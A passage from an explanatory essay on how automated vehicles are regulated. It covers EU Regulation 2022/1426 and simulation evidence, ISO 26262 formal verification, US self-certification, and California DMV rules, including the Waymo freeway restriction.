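The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, follow a similar pattern and add reporting on vehicles in service. They also allow makers to use simulation as evidence if they show that their simulation tools are credible. The rules therefore require the transfer argument for simulation, and a maker who relied on a proof about a traffic model would face the same question of whether that model is credible.

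ISO 26262, the industry's standard for functional safety, recommends formal verification of individual software units at the two highest risk levels, though less strongly than it recommends other methods. This verification checks whether a piece of code meets its specification, so the recommendation would fit the planner check at Bosch better than a proof about traffic.

The United States does not require comparable federal approval before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA intervenes afterwards, mainly through investigations and recalls. States can add their own conditions. Sierra Daily News reports that California's updated regulations set stricter criteria for showing that a vehicle is ready for a permit, add new standards for remote operators and broaden data reporting.

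The Californian rules also cover events that a lane model leaves out. Local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars may not enter and that cars already inside must leave. Cars can then rely partly on a message from the authorities, rather than on their cameras alone, to recognise such events. This works only if officials have declared a zone and the cars receive the message and act on it.

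The DMV's restrictions on Waymo's freeway driving in California remain until the company shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions" against the faults that led to the ban. The DMV has not set a crash rate or a mathematical test for Waymo's return. A proof that Waymo's lane changes avoid other cars would not meet the condition, because the ban concerns cars that drove in closed lanes and hit nothing there.
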